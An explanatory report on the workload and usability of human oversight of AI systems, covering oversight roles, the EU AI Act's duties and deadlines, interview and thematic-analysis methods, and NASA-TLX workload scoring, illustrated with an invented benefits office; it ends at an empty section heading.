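# Workload and usability of human oversight of AI: how to measure and improve them

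## What oversight procedures ask of people

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system or its outputs, with the authority to intervene, to reduce risk. Overseers may be caseworkers, clinicians, intelligence analysts, military commanders or software developers. They usually follow an oversight procedure, a series of steps that specifies what to look at and when, what to decide, what to record and whom to tell. Legislators and employers rely on these procedures to guard against AI's mistakes, and researchers have begun to study whether people can carry them out.

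### A day of reviewing benefit cases

In an invented but typical case, an official in a benefits office has seven hours to review forty applications, or ten and a half minutes each. An AI system has ranked them overnight by how likely each is to contain an error or a false statement. For each file, the official first reads the form, the bank statements, the score and any reasons the software displays for it. The official then compares the flag with the evidence. The system has flagged one applicant because two employers paid her in the same month, and her payslips may show a second job or only a late final wage from the old one. Next, the official decides whether to pay, refuse, ask for documents or move the file down the queue against the ranking, and records the decision. Occasionally the official also escalates a problem, for example when the system has flagged three applicants from the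 same cleaning company in one week and a fault in the system seems more likely than dishonesty by all three.

Reading takes longer as files get longer. Comparing requires knowledge of the benefit rules and of how this particular system goes wrong, and escalating is pointless unless somebody has time to answer. Recording an override, a decision to reject or change the AI's output, often takes more work than recording agreement. Suppose the official can agree with the ranking in one click but must type for five minutes to justify each override. Eight overrides then take forty minutes, nearly as long as four files, so an official who is behind schedule has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the applicant. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest that overseers may also let a bad output stand when they know that an override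 means filing a report and doubt they could explain themselves well.

The cleaners' files also show why one person is rarely enough. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to appoint and train somebody to do it. Organisations often divide the work among several people. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs; systemic oversight, in which developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system; and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. The official can correct the three files, but only somebody responsible for systemic oversight can keep a fourth from going wrong.

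Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describe three levels of ambition. The lowest is for a person to take over when the AI fails. The next is for the person to detect inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. The highest is synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. An office that only needs someone to take over during a breakdown can staff and train differently from one that expects synergy, so an evaluator should find out early which level the office has promised.

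### Approving and correcting

Much of what a procedure demands of an overseer depends on what happens if the overseer does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) base their account of human involvement on this point in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. Suppose the benefits office sends no payment until the official approves it. The approval is then a necessary step in the process, which they call a "gate". They reserve the term "human in the loop", which is often used loosely, for this case. If each payment instead goes out at five o'clock unless the official stops it, the process runs by itself and the official is a "switch" who can correct it from outside. They call this a "human on the loop". A widely used scale of automation places the two arrangements at adjacent levels, five and six, which makes the difference look like only a small increase in the machine's authority.

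A gate creates work in proportion to the number of cases. When the official at the gate falls behind, the queue grows, claimants wait for their money and managers notice, so the official is under pressure to clear it. Gates are also where approval fatigue sets in, which is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many requests in a row. An official at a switch has to choose where to look and keep looking even when nothing seems wrong. When that official falls behind, wrong payments go out with the right ones, and there is no visible sign of a problem.

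An overseer can correct an AI system at three times. One is during live oversight, when the overseer can still act before the output takes effect, however long ago the system produced it. For example, if the system prepares payments all morning and the office holds them for a review at five, Baum and Laux still count the review as live, with a delay. Live oversight requires the overseer's attention before a deadline that the process sets.

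When people oversee a system after it has acted, they have no deadline, but they can no longer save the individual case. They read logs or audit a sample and correct the system's future behaviour. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed university tutors who did this while reviewing an AI learning assistant's chats with students. Overseers have to spot patterns across many cases, and they may never see whether a correction had any effect.

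Oversight in advance means that people set limits before the system runs. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in an autonomous car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The benefits office might bar the system from delaying any application that mentions eviction. People have to anticipate problems but hardly need to watch the system. They also have to revisit the limits, since Baum and Laux count a limit as oversight only if people can revise it in light of how the system behaves; otherwise it is a design choice. They expect this form of oversight to matter more for AI agents, which may act too fast and too often for anyone to review each step.

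Baum and Laux also hold that approving is not in itself oversight. They define an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and to intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on every file without judging it doesn't meet that definition, even though the process cannot run without the click. Most employers use the word more loosely, but the strict definition separates two tasks in the benefits official's job. Approving files is part of running the process, while noticing that the ranking is unfair to cleaners is overseeing it. The office has given both tasks to one person, to do in the same working hours.

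The two roles can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates but must also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking, which the manager can do only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Baum and Laux propose adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation and using software that shows where the person's decisions differ from an outside benchmark. They concede that neither remedy removes the conflict. Long use of a system creates another difficulty. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive care clinician whose own sense of which cases are dangerous has come to follow the warning system's predictions. The clinician can still override an alert but is no longer a fully independent check on the system.

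### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person in the right position to oversee an AI system may still be unable to do so. Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers must meet four conditions to be effective.

- **Access to knowledge.** The overseer knows enough about the system, the risk and the available remedies to choose a suitable action. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Power to intervene.** The overseer's action makes a real difference. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an override that the payment software erases in its next nightly run.
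- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and follow through, which includes keeping attention on the task. Severe lack of sleep defeats this condition, and so may boredom.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings of people of colour has knowledge, power and self-control, and makes matters worse.

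The authors argue that the first three together amount to moral responsibility. If they are right, an organisation that gives its official ten minutes for a file that takes twenty to understand has also lost much of its justification for blaming the official afterwards.

Sterz and colleagues also link common features of work to the four conditions. Time pressure impairs knowledge, and it can remove the power to act when an overseer has only a moment to override the system. Exhaustion impairs knowledge, self-control and intentions. They base these links on argument and earlier research in psychology, and did not test whether overseers who meet the conditions catch more errors. The scheme helps identify what a procedure lacks, but it gives little help in deciding how many minutes an overseer needs.

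*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where specialists from several disciplines adopted the same four conditions. They also listed human factors: situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next), cognitive biases, workload, attention, motivation, training and collaboration between overseers. One working group called this "old human factors wine in a new bottle", and the problems are familiar from aviation and nuclear power. These factors help explain how a condition can hold on paper but fail in practice. For example, the official has access to the payslips in the file but does not open them with only one minute left.

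### The legal duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act turns parts of this into law for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission's *Article 14* page, as amended to July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission's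 *Article 26* page).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers overseers' knowledge and power to intervene well, but it covers their self-control less. It sets no caseload limit or minimum time per case, and it refers to remaining aware of automation bias, which is weaker than resisting it. An official who can describe automation bias in a training session can still accept a system's score uncritically when tired at the end of the day.

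These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new date for Annex III is 2 December 2027 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*; Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028 (Legal 500, 2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities get no permanent exemption, but the final deadline for certain systems they use is 2 August 2030 (FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, *AI Act update*).

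The benefits office could therefore have until 2030, if the duty covers its ranking tool. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, and mentions that unexplained AI decisions on benefit applications can hurt people. But the oversight duties do not apply to systems that only perform a "preparatory task", and a legal talk in the Dagstuhl report treats the limits of that exception as an open question. An office might well argue that a tool that sorts files falls within the exception.

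Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux think a person who approves decisions with little scrutiny could satisfy this wording, so they think Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better.

### Workload, trust and related terms

Several of the terms above overlap in everyday use, but an evaluator needs to distinguish them. *Workload* is the demand a task places on a person relative to the time and attention the person has. Forty two-page forms are a light day's work, but forty files with thirty-page medical reports are too much for one day, even though the number of cases is the same. *Usability* is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily people can do a task with a given tool or procedure. If the official must open three windows and retype a case number to see the payslips beside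 the score, the procedure has a usability problem that will also increase workload.

*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the AI or the procedure will do what it should. *Reliance* is a behaviour, acting on the AI's output. An official who opens only the ten highest-ranked files and passes the other thirty relies on the ranking, but may not trust it and may simply have run out of time. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace observing what people do. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows right outputs and rejects wrong ones.

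*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, an official might enter the system's income figure even though the payslip on the same screen shows a different one. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. An official monitoring a stream of automatic payments might stop a duplicate at nine o'clock but miss an identical one at eleven.

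### Too much to do and too little

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Automation takes over the parts of a process that people used to practise and leaves them to monitor the machine and step in when it fails. Baum and Laux, who take up her argument, stress that the remaining task is often harder than the old one and falls to people who now have less practice and are less engaged with the work. Moving the benefits official from gate to switch may make the job harder even while cutting the number of clicks to almost nothing. Sterz and colleagues note the further irony that organisations often adopt an AI system in the hope that it will outperform human experts, then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

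Overload harms checking because the official has no time to open the payslips. Having too little to do also harms it, because attention drifts and the official stops expecting errors. If the ranking is wrong in one file out of two hundred, an official who sees forty files a day meets an error about once a week, and on most days careful checking finds nothing. Turning to other work is then a reasonable response, and if no harm follows for a while, it can become what psychologists call learned carelessness. A more accurate system makes this worse because it gives the official fewer reminders that checking matters. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles when the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They offer it as an illustration and report no measurements, so it supports this explanation but doesn't show how little activity is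 too little. They also mention that overseers in badly designed jobs may override good outputs just to feel needed.

Overloaded officials and bored officials leave the same record, a long list of approvals. A manager who sees only that record might cut the caseload when the problem is monotony, or add cases when the problem is haste. A seeded error, which is a known mistake placed among the real cases, would show that checking has failed, but the manager would also need to measure workload to find out why.

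Both problems can also occur in one shift. The Dagstuhl participants discussed a remote overseer of driverless vehicles who does other work until a vehicle requests help. The overseer must then switch tasks at once, work out the situation remotely and may have to choose between several simultaneous requests. That overseer's average workload over the shift could look moderate.

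## Interviewing and observing overseers

Overseers usually know whether they were rushed or bored, which a list of their approvals does not show. It makes sense to watch them work and talk to them before choosing a questionnaire or test, because an evaluator who has never seen the work may well measure the wrong part of it.

### Choosing people and watching them work

The evaluator should recruit people who did the checking last week. A team leader who wrote the procedure is also worth an hour's interview, but to learn how the checking ought to run rather than how it does. The overseers interviewed should include both new and experienced people, and both those who override the AI often and those who almost never do. Someone who recently left the job is especially useful, since interviews with current staff miss those who quit because they found it unbearable.

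People who volunteer for interviews do not always do the work being studied. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, screened software developers by questionnaire, then used the first questions of each interview as a second check and excluded one person. Of the 17 they kept, 12 worked for the researchers' own employer, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere hesitate. An evaluator inside a benefits office has easy access to officials, but they may fear that their manager will hear about their complaints, so they need to know beforehand who will read the transcripts.

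Evaluators should observe overseers before interviewing them, because people leave out whatever has become habit. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers observed staff meetings and based their interview questions on what they saw. They then interviewed 20 people, from programme directors to caseworkers and data specialists, and asked about particular moments, such as a participant's visible dislike of one algorithm. In the benefits office, the evaluator might sit beside an official for a morning and note which window the official opens first, when the payslips come up and what is on the sticky notes. People are more careful when somebody is watching, so a second or third visit is likely to be more informative than the first.

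Interviews work best when they stay close to real decisions. An official asked "How often do you check the payslips?" may give the answer in the manual, which is harder to do when the question is "Take this file from Tuesday, where you agreed with the ranking. What did you look at?" The evaluator should pick some of the files from the log, including dull ones, because officials who choose for themselves will remember the striking cases. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and they acknowledge that this order shaped the categories they later reported, as any interview guide does to some extent.

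A single interview also covers only one week. An official may struggle with the software in the first month and be bored by the third, and a benefits office is busier at some times of year. Talking to officials for fifteen minutes every week or two shows which complaints fade and which grow.

Overseers tend to complain about the AI and the procedure together, but the two kinds of complaint need different remedies. Interviewers can separate them by asking whether the complaint would remain if the AI were always right. An official who is tired of flags on final wages from old jobs is complaining about the AI. One who has to retype a case number to see the payslips would be just as annoyed if the AI made no mistakes, so that complaint is about the procedure. Some complaints are about both, such as one about false flags that take five minutes each to dismiss.

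### Questions to ask

These eight questions were written for the benefits office and would need only small changes for use elsewhere. The first three are about burden, the next three are about usefulness, and the last two are about trust.

1. Think of the last file you finished. What did you open, in what order, and what did you skip?
2. Which step yesterday took the most time for the least benefit?
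3. When did you last run short of time, and what did you drop first?
4. When did the score or its reasons last change your mind about a file?
5. How does checking the ranking differ from assessing the case yourself?
6. What happened after the last override or problem you reported?
7. On what sort of file would you accept the ranking without opening the documents, and how did you come to feel that way?
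8. When did you last suspect that the AI was wrong but let its output stand? What would changing it have involved?

Question 5 adapts one from *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), which people answered right after checking an AI's marking of student tests. Question 8 asks the official to admit something, so it belongs near the end, once they have some reason to be frank. The two trust questions also cover reliance, which "Do you trust the system?" would not.

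### From transcript to codes to themes

Thematic analysis is a way of finding patterns across interviews. The analyst labels passages with short descriptions, called codes, and groups the codes into themes. In the widely used "reflexive" version, which the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, the analyst's judgement is part of the method. Joy, Braun and Clarke ask analysts to acknowledge their role in producing the findings (*Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis*), and Terry and Hayfield (2025) treat subjectivity as a resource (*Reflexive thematic analysis and men's embodiment following injury or illness*). A former caseworker and a software designer will each notice things in an interview that the other misses. Both should write down what they expect to find before they begin.

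The work usually has six phases. In the first, the analyst reads every transcript through, listens to the recordings and notes first impressions. In the second, the analyst codes each relevant passage. Suppose officials in the invented benefits office made these four remarks:

| What the official said | Code |
|---|---|
| "Agreeing is one click. Disagreeing is an essay." | Disagreeing takes longer than agreeing |
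| "Two employers again. It's always the last wage from the old job." | Same false alarm keeps returning |
| "I reported the cleaners in March and never heard back." | No answer to a report |
| "I type my reasons in the box. I assume somebody reads the box." | Unsure whether anyone reads reasons |

A good code keeps the point of the passage. "Time" would be a poor code for the first remark because it would lose the comparison. Real projects produce many more codes than this. *Mental Health Recovery in Social Psychiatric Policies*, for example, drew 119 codes from 23 texts.

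In the third phase, the analyst groups codes into provisional themes. Here the first two codes might go under "too little time" and the others under "nobody replies". In the fourth phase, the analyst tests those themes against the transcripts, and careless analyses usually go wrong at this point. On rereading, the analyst finds that the official who complained about essays was describing a quiet Friday, so shortage of time cannot be the whole explanation. Another official mentions that a team leader rang back within the hour about a suspicious claim. This shows that officials get replies when they report claimants, but not when they report problems with the software.

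In the fifth phase, the analyst defines and names the themes. "Disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing" now replaces "too little time", and "reports about the system lead to nothing" replaces "nobody replies". The false-alarm code fits neither theme and goes into a separate group about the AI itself. A theme should be a claim somebody could dispute, which "workload" is not. In the last phase, the analyst writes up each theme with quotations and the cases that don't fit. "Too little time" would have led the office to hire staff, while the revised themes suggest shortening the override form and assigning a person to answer reports.

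The phases of analysis overlap. In *What do editors of medical journals think about opportunities and barriers*, the two analysts alternated several times between coding and developing themes.

### How many interviews are enough

Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) traces the idea to the sociologists Glaser and Strauss, who in 1967 defined it more narrowly as the point at which further data stop developing a theory.

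*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* cites several published estimates of how many interviews are enough. One team analysed 60 interviews with a fairly uniform group on a focused topic and found that themes had saturated by the twelfth. Another reached saturation at the seventeenth, and a study across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40. One proposed stopping rule is to analyse ten interviews, then continue until three in a row bring no new ideas. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* adds that loosely structured questions and less knowledgeable participants may require more interviews.

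Guest, Namey and Chen's method measures how much new information later interviews add, as a percentage. The analyst counts the distinct codes in a first batch of interviews, counts the new codes in each later run of interviews, and divides the second number by the first. If four officials yield 40 codes and the next two add three, the new information is 7.5 per cent. If the two after that add one, it is 2.5 per cent, below the common threshold of 5 per cent. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of aged-care homes that used this method, the first family carer's interview produced 22 codes and the fifth produced no new ones.

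Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject such calculations for thematic analysis. They argue that analysts create themes by interpreting what people say, so there is no fixed number of themes to find. They have a point, since coding the same transcripts more finely would give a different percentage. The calculation is still a useful guard against stopping too early, for example after three interviews. An office with only eight overseers can interview them all and doesn't need the calculation.

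### What interviews leave open

Even a saturated set of interviews provides little evidence of how often a problem occurs. If six of eight officials mention retyping case numbers, the evaluator knows that the problem exists and is easy to recall, but not how many times a day it happens or how common it is in other offices. The two who did not mention it may not have thought of it. A log or a survey is the right way to measure frequency.

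Interviews and observation also cannot establish causes. An official may sincerely blame tiredness for errors missed in later files when those files were also the hardest. Separating the effects of tiredness and difficulty requires changing the order of the files for some officials and comparing results.

The most serious gap between what overseers say and what they do concerns checking. Some may wrongly believe that they open the payslips, and few will volunteer that they stopped months ago. Records of what people did when the AI was wrong are much better evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined such records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Some of the scores they saw were wrong, so the researchers could study how workers actually decided in those cases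 instead of relying on their recollections.

### Five characteristics of oversight work

Interviewees talk about what bothers them, so an evaluator can easily overlook aspects of the work that nobody mentions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues drew up a fuller list using SMART, a model from work psychology named after five characteristics of good work: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. They divided these into twelve considerations for people who design oversight interfaces.

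Stimulating work uses a variety of skills and seems worthwhile to the person doing it. Mastery means that overseers understand the AI and their own role, and get feedback on their progress and the effect of their interventions. Autonomous work leaves them some choice about when and how to check. Relational work connects them with other overseers and with the people the decisions affect. The researchers also include the relationship with the AI, but warn that a humanlike system may bias its overseer. Work is tolerable when the load is manageable and the duties do not conflict. A benefits official who must be thorough with every file and also clear forty a day has both too much work and conflicting duties.

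The twelve considerations came partly from that model and partly from four workshops, each with three people who had marked student work in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 short answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which all four groups later judged inefficient. They came to prefer checking selected answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those of students just below the pass mark. One participant looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away, while another in the same group looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and enjoyed the task more.

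In a second session, the groups built paper models of the interface they wanted. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it drew them back into marking. All four added ways to sort or group the answers, and one added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers. Throughout the discussions, participants wanted to understand their role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with others.

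The workshops are a good source of ideas but weak evidence about how oversight feels. Nobody did the job for longer than 20 minutes, and the researchers did not test whether the proposed interfaces helped people find errors. Interviewers can also learn from a flaw in the set-up. The written introduction warned participants that such a task could be tiring, frustrating and hard, and some then reported feeling tired and frustrated. They may well have felt that way without the warning, but it is hard to know.

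### Three months with eight tutors

The study by Faas and colleagues of tutors overseeing an AI learning assistant, mentioned earlier, avoids several of these problems because oversight was part of the tutors' real job. The assistant helped 159 students with exercises for a university statistics course. Eight tutors, who also taught weekly classes and marked exercises, read anonymised logs of the students' conversations with the assistant. They had to comment on at least five conversations a week, saying how the assistant should have behaved.

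One researcher sat in on twelve weekly staff meetings and took notes, but did not join in or record the meetings. After six and twelve weeks, the tutors attended workshops where they wrote down their experiences alone and then sorted them in groups. Over the term, they also filled in four questionnaires on their psychological needs, the characteristics of the work and the usability of the interface. None of the researchers belonged to the team that ran the course, which should have made criticism easier.

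The tutors found the load manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they worked, but they disliked the monotony. Six of the eight raised it at the first workshop and all eight at the second, using words like "boring" and "tedious". Seven said at the first workshop that they could not see whether their comments had any effect, and all eight said so at the second. One tutor described the task as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Over the term, the tutors mentioned oversight less and less in their weekly meetings, a sign of fading interest that only an observer would have noticed. The questionnaires, by contrast, showed no clear difference in stimulation between overseeing the assistant and the rest of the tutoring job.

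In week nine the researchers introduced six changes, five to the interface and one to the assistant:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Seven tutors valued the control, though the task still felt repetitive |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community; tutors had already been swapping examples privately |
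| Inbox with comments on the tutor's own reviews | Welcome, but the comments came too rarely |
| Button to save a conversation for later | Little needed for managing time; one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Messages to students | Gave some tutors a more direct way to act, but little connection, since students were anonymous and could not reply |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on tutors' comments | Made the purpose of the work clearer; tutors wanted such changes to continue |

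Mastery ratings rose for seven tutors and stayed level for the eighth. Yet seven of the eight rated the task as no more relational than before, despite their enthusiasm for the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that some contact with colleagues made the tutors notice how little they had. That is plausible, but it can't be checked with the study's data. Tolerability ratings also fell somewhat, possibly because both tutoring and the tutors' own courses get busier at the end of term.

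### Why a better screen could not show the effect

The tutors saw little effect from their comments because, for most of the term, the comments did not change the assistant. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of the comments before letting them change what students saw, so the researchers used them only once, for the week-nine revision. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a tutor who commented in week four could see no result in week five. Redesigning the screen could not have fixed this. Someone would have had to decide which comments to adopt, adopt them regularly and report back to the tutors. The tutors had very little power to intervene, which is one of the four conditions for effective oversight, and this probably caused part of their boredom.

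The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One noticed that they had called a behaviour a problem in one conversation and its opposite a problem in another. An interface can display a standard or show tutors where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team or the provider has to decide what the assistant ought to do. The benefits official who reported the cleaners' files is in a similar position, because an automatic thank-you message would not change the ranking.

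The study's most solid result is the complaint about invisible effects, because nearly everyone made it on two occasions and the set-up gives an obvious reason for it. The benefits of the filter and the sharing page are less certain, but promising enough for another office to try them. The study covered one course and eight people, seven of them men and all studying computing-related subjects. There was no control group, and all six changes were introduced together about three weeks before the end, so it is impossible to tell how much each one contributed. The researchers did not measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes after the changes. They also sorted the tutors' remarks under five characteristics chosen in advance, which makes it less surprising that all five turned up.

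### What managers say

For *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) interviewed ten managers in Spain for about an hour each between March and May 2023. They worked in airlines, hotels, banking and retail, mostly with systems for tasks such as setting prices or forecasting demand. Two interviews with a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist served as a comparison. Salgado-Criado grouped the answers into five dimensions that shape oversight: how significant the decisions are, what goals the oversight serves, how complex the system is, what skills overseers have, and the organisation's culture and lines of accountability.

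These managers could often get the AI changed. A data science director at a retail chain described altering a pricing model directly when shops needed to clear stock that the algorithm was holding for a better margin. A hotel marketing manager had a photo-selection system adjusted because it kept choosing pictures of young women in swimming pools, which sold rooms but did not suit the brand. A retail analyst called the sales season fun but very stressful, because analysts then have a direct effect on the business. The tutors, by contrast, had a bearable workload but hardly any effect. Giving overseers real influence may also add some stress, which is a reason to ask about both.

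Influence does not always make results easy to see, either. When demand fell, managers found it hard to tell whether the AI's price or the market was the cause. They also said that teams check a new system closely, then move to summary figures once it seems reliable, and that analysts may then stop examining it properly. This matches the learned carelessness described earlier, although it rests on managers' impressions and not on any record of missed errors.

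Salgado-Criado declared saturation after two batches of five interviews. That seems early for ten people in several industries and five kinds of job, and Salgado-Criado names the small number of organisations as the paper's main limitation. Boredom is not among the five dimensions, perhaps because managers did not notice it or because pricing work is more varied than reading chat logs. An evaluator could find out which by asking a manager and an overseer, separately, to describe how the office handled the same recent file.

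## Measuring workload

Interviews can reveal that officials are short of time. But an office that shortens its override form also needs a repeatable measure to tell whether the work has become easier, and by how much. The usual choice is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a short questionnaire that people fill in after a task.

### Six scales and fifteen choices

Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, defined workload as the cost to a person of reaching a given level of performance. Two officials with the same forty files can therefore have different workloads if one knows the benefit rules better or sets a higher standard. Hart and Staveland used ratings of ten factors from 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to flight simulation, to develop six scales. Each scale is a line divided into 20 intervals and scored from 0 to 100.

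The scales don't contribute equally to every job, so the full version also collects weights. The person sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. Here is how one benefits official might rate a morning of reviewing files:

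| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | Own success, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 75 | 3 | 225 |
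| Frustration | Feeling irritated, stressed or discouraged | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Total | | 330 | 15 | 1,040 |

The weighted score is 1,040 divided by 15, or 69.3. The unweighted, or "raw," score is the average of the six ratings, 330 divided by 6, or 55.0.

Both scores are for the same morning, so nobody should compare a weighted score with a raw one. The weighted score is higher here because the official's highest ratings are on the scales with the largest weights, and the low physical rating has a weight of zero instead of the one sixth it has in the raw score. An office that used the weighted version in March and the raw one in June could report a 14-point improvement without having changed anything. The gap also occurs in real data. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) gave the full questionnaire to seven people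 after a chart-reading task, and the average score was 65.3 with weights and 51.8 without.

Researchers disagree about whether the weights are worth collecting. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, of which 29 compared the weighted and raw versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". Pahr and Di Bartolomeo defend the weights because the weights show which demands matter to each person. In their test, however, the full version took a median of 156 seconds to fill in, compared with 81 for the raw version, and people found it more frustrating. These figures are rough because one group had seven people and the other had ten.

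For overseers who answer many times during working hours, the raw version is probably the better choice. Weights are most useful in a first round, when the evaluator is still learning where the load comes from. They should come from people who have just done the work. Hart and Staveland first tried weights based on each person's general idea of workload, but found that the causes of load in the particular task mattered more. The NASA manual allows one set of weights for several versions of a similar task, so the benefits office could collect one set for reviewing files and another for auditing logs.

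### Common errors

On the performance scale, a low number means good performance, which is the opposite of what many people expect. The NASA manual warns that this order "has been confusing for some people", and Hart and Staveland thought spoken ratings were the most likely to cause this confusion. An official who is pleased with their work and marks 90 instead of 10 adds 13 points to the raw score. Printing "good" and "poor" at the ends of the scale helps. So does keeping the definitions on the screen, which Pahr and Di Bartolomeo recommend for all six scales.

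The performance scale is also a weak measure for oversight because it records how well overseers think they did, and an overseer who misses an error usually doesn't know it. An overseer who works carelessly can therefore rate their performance as good, which lowers their workload score.

Evaluators also change the response range, for example to seven boxes or a scale from 0 to 10. Multiplying the answers afterwards makes the numbers look standard but does not restore the finer steps. According to *Design Matters* (2025), the visual design of the scale and the way researchers round the ratings also affect results. When Hart and Staveland had people rate the same tasks on paper and on a computer, the computer ratings averaged 7 points higher. The ranking of the tasks hardly changed, so an office can use either medium if it uses the same one each time.

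A single overall score can hide which demand is high. Suppose a second official, who watches automatic payments, gives ratings of 65, 10, 15, 70, 80 and 90 in the order of the table. The raw score is again 55.0, but this official feels almost no time pressure, is very frustrated and thinks the work is going badly. A smaller caseload might help the first official but would do little for the second. Hart notes that watching for rare events can be an extremely high workload because it is boring, so a high score does not necessarily mean someone has too many cases. Evaluators should report all six ratings beside any total.

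Ratings collected long after the event depend on memory. A questionnaire about "this week" given on Friday afternoon will largely reflect Friday's work, so it is better to ask straight after a defined batch of work, such as the last ten files. Where interrupting is impossible, people can rate their work later while watching a recording of it. In simulator studies described in the NASA manual, ratings made this way correlated highly with those given at the time. What people did just before also influences their ratings. An official who uses the AI-assisted procedure after a miserable hour with the old one may rate it as easier out of relief, so half the officials should try the procedures in the opposite order.

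### What counts as a high score

There is no established score above which workload is too high, so a limit such as 60 is arbitrary. Hart looked for such a "redline" in the literature and thought the field was a long way from a useful one, because people rate a task relative to the other tasks they have in mind.

Published averages give some sense of scale. Hertzum's *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* pooled 87 health-care studies and found a mean of 49 for clinicians in real settings, with nurses at 63 and physicians at 40. For office work, *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from paid online participants. Converted from totals out of 600, these are about 20 out of 100 for buying items on a simple shopping site, 46 for questioning a chatbot to solve a mystery and 48 for drafting an email from an attachment.

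An official's raw score of 55 is higher than all three office figures, but those figures are averages of what other people reported, not safety limits. The office's own earlier scores are a better comparison, provided the same people rate the same kind of work. If the office also tests overseers with seeded errors, it may learn the scores at which its staff start to miss them, which would give it some evidence for setting its own limit.

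### Doubts about validity

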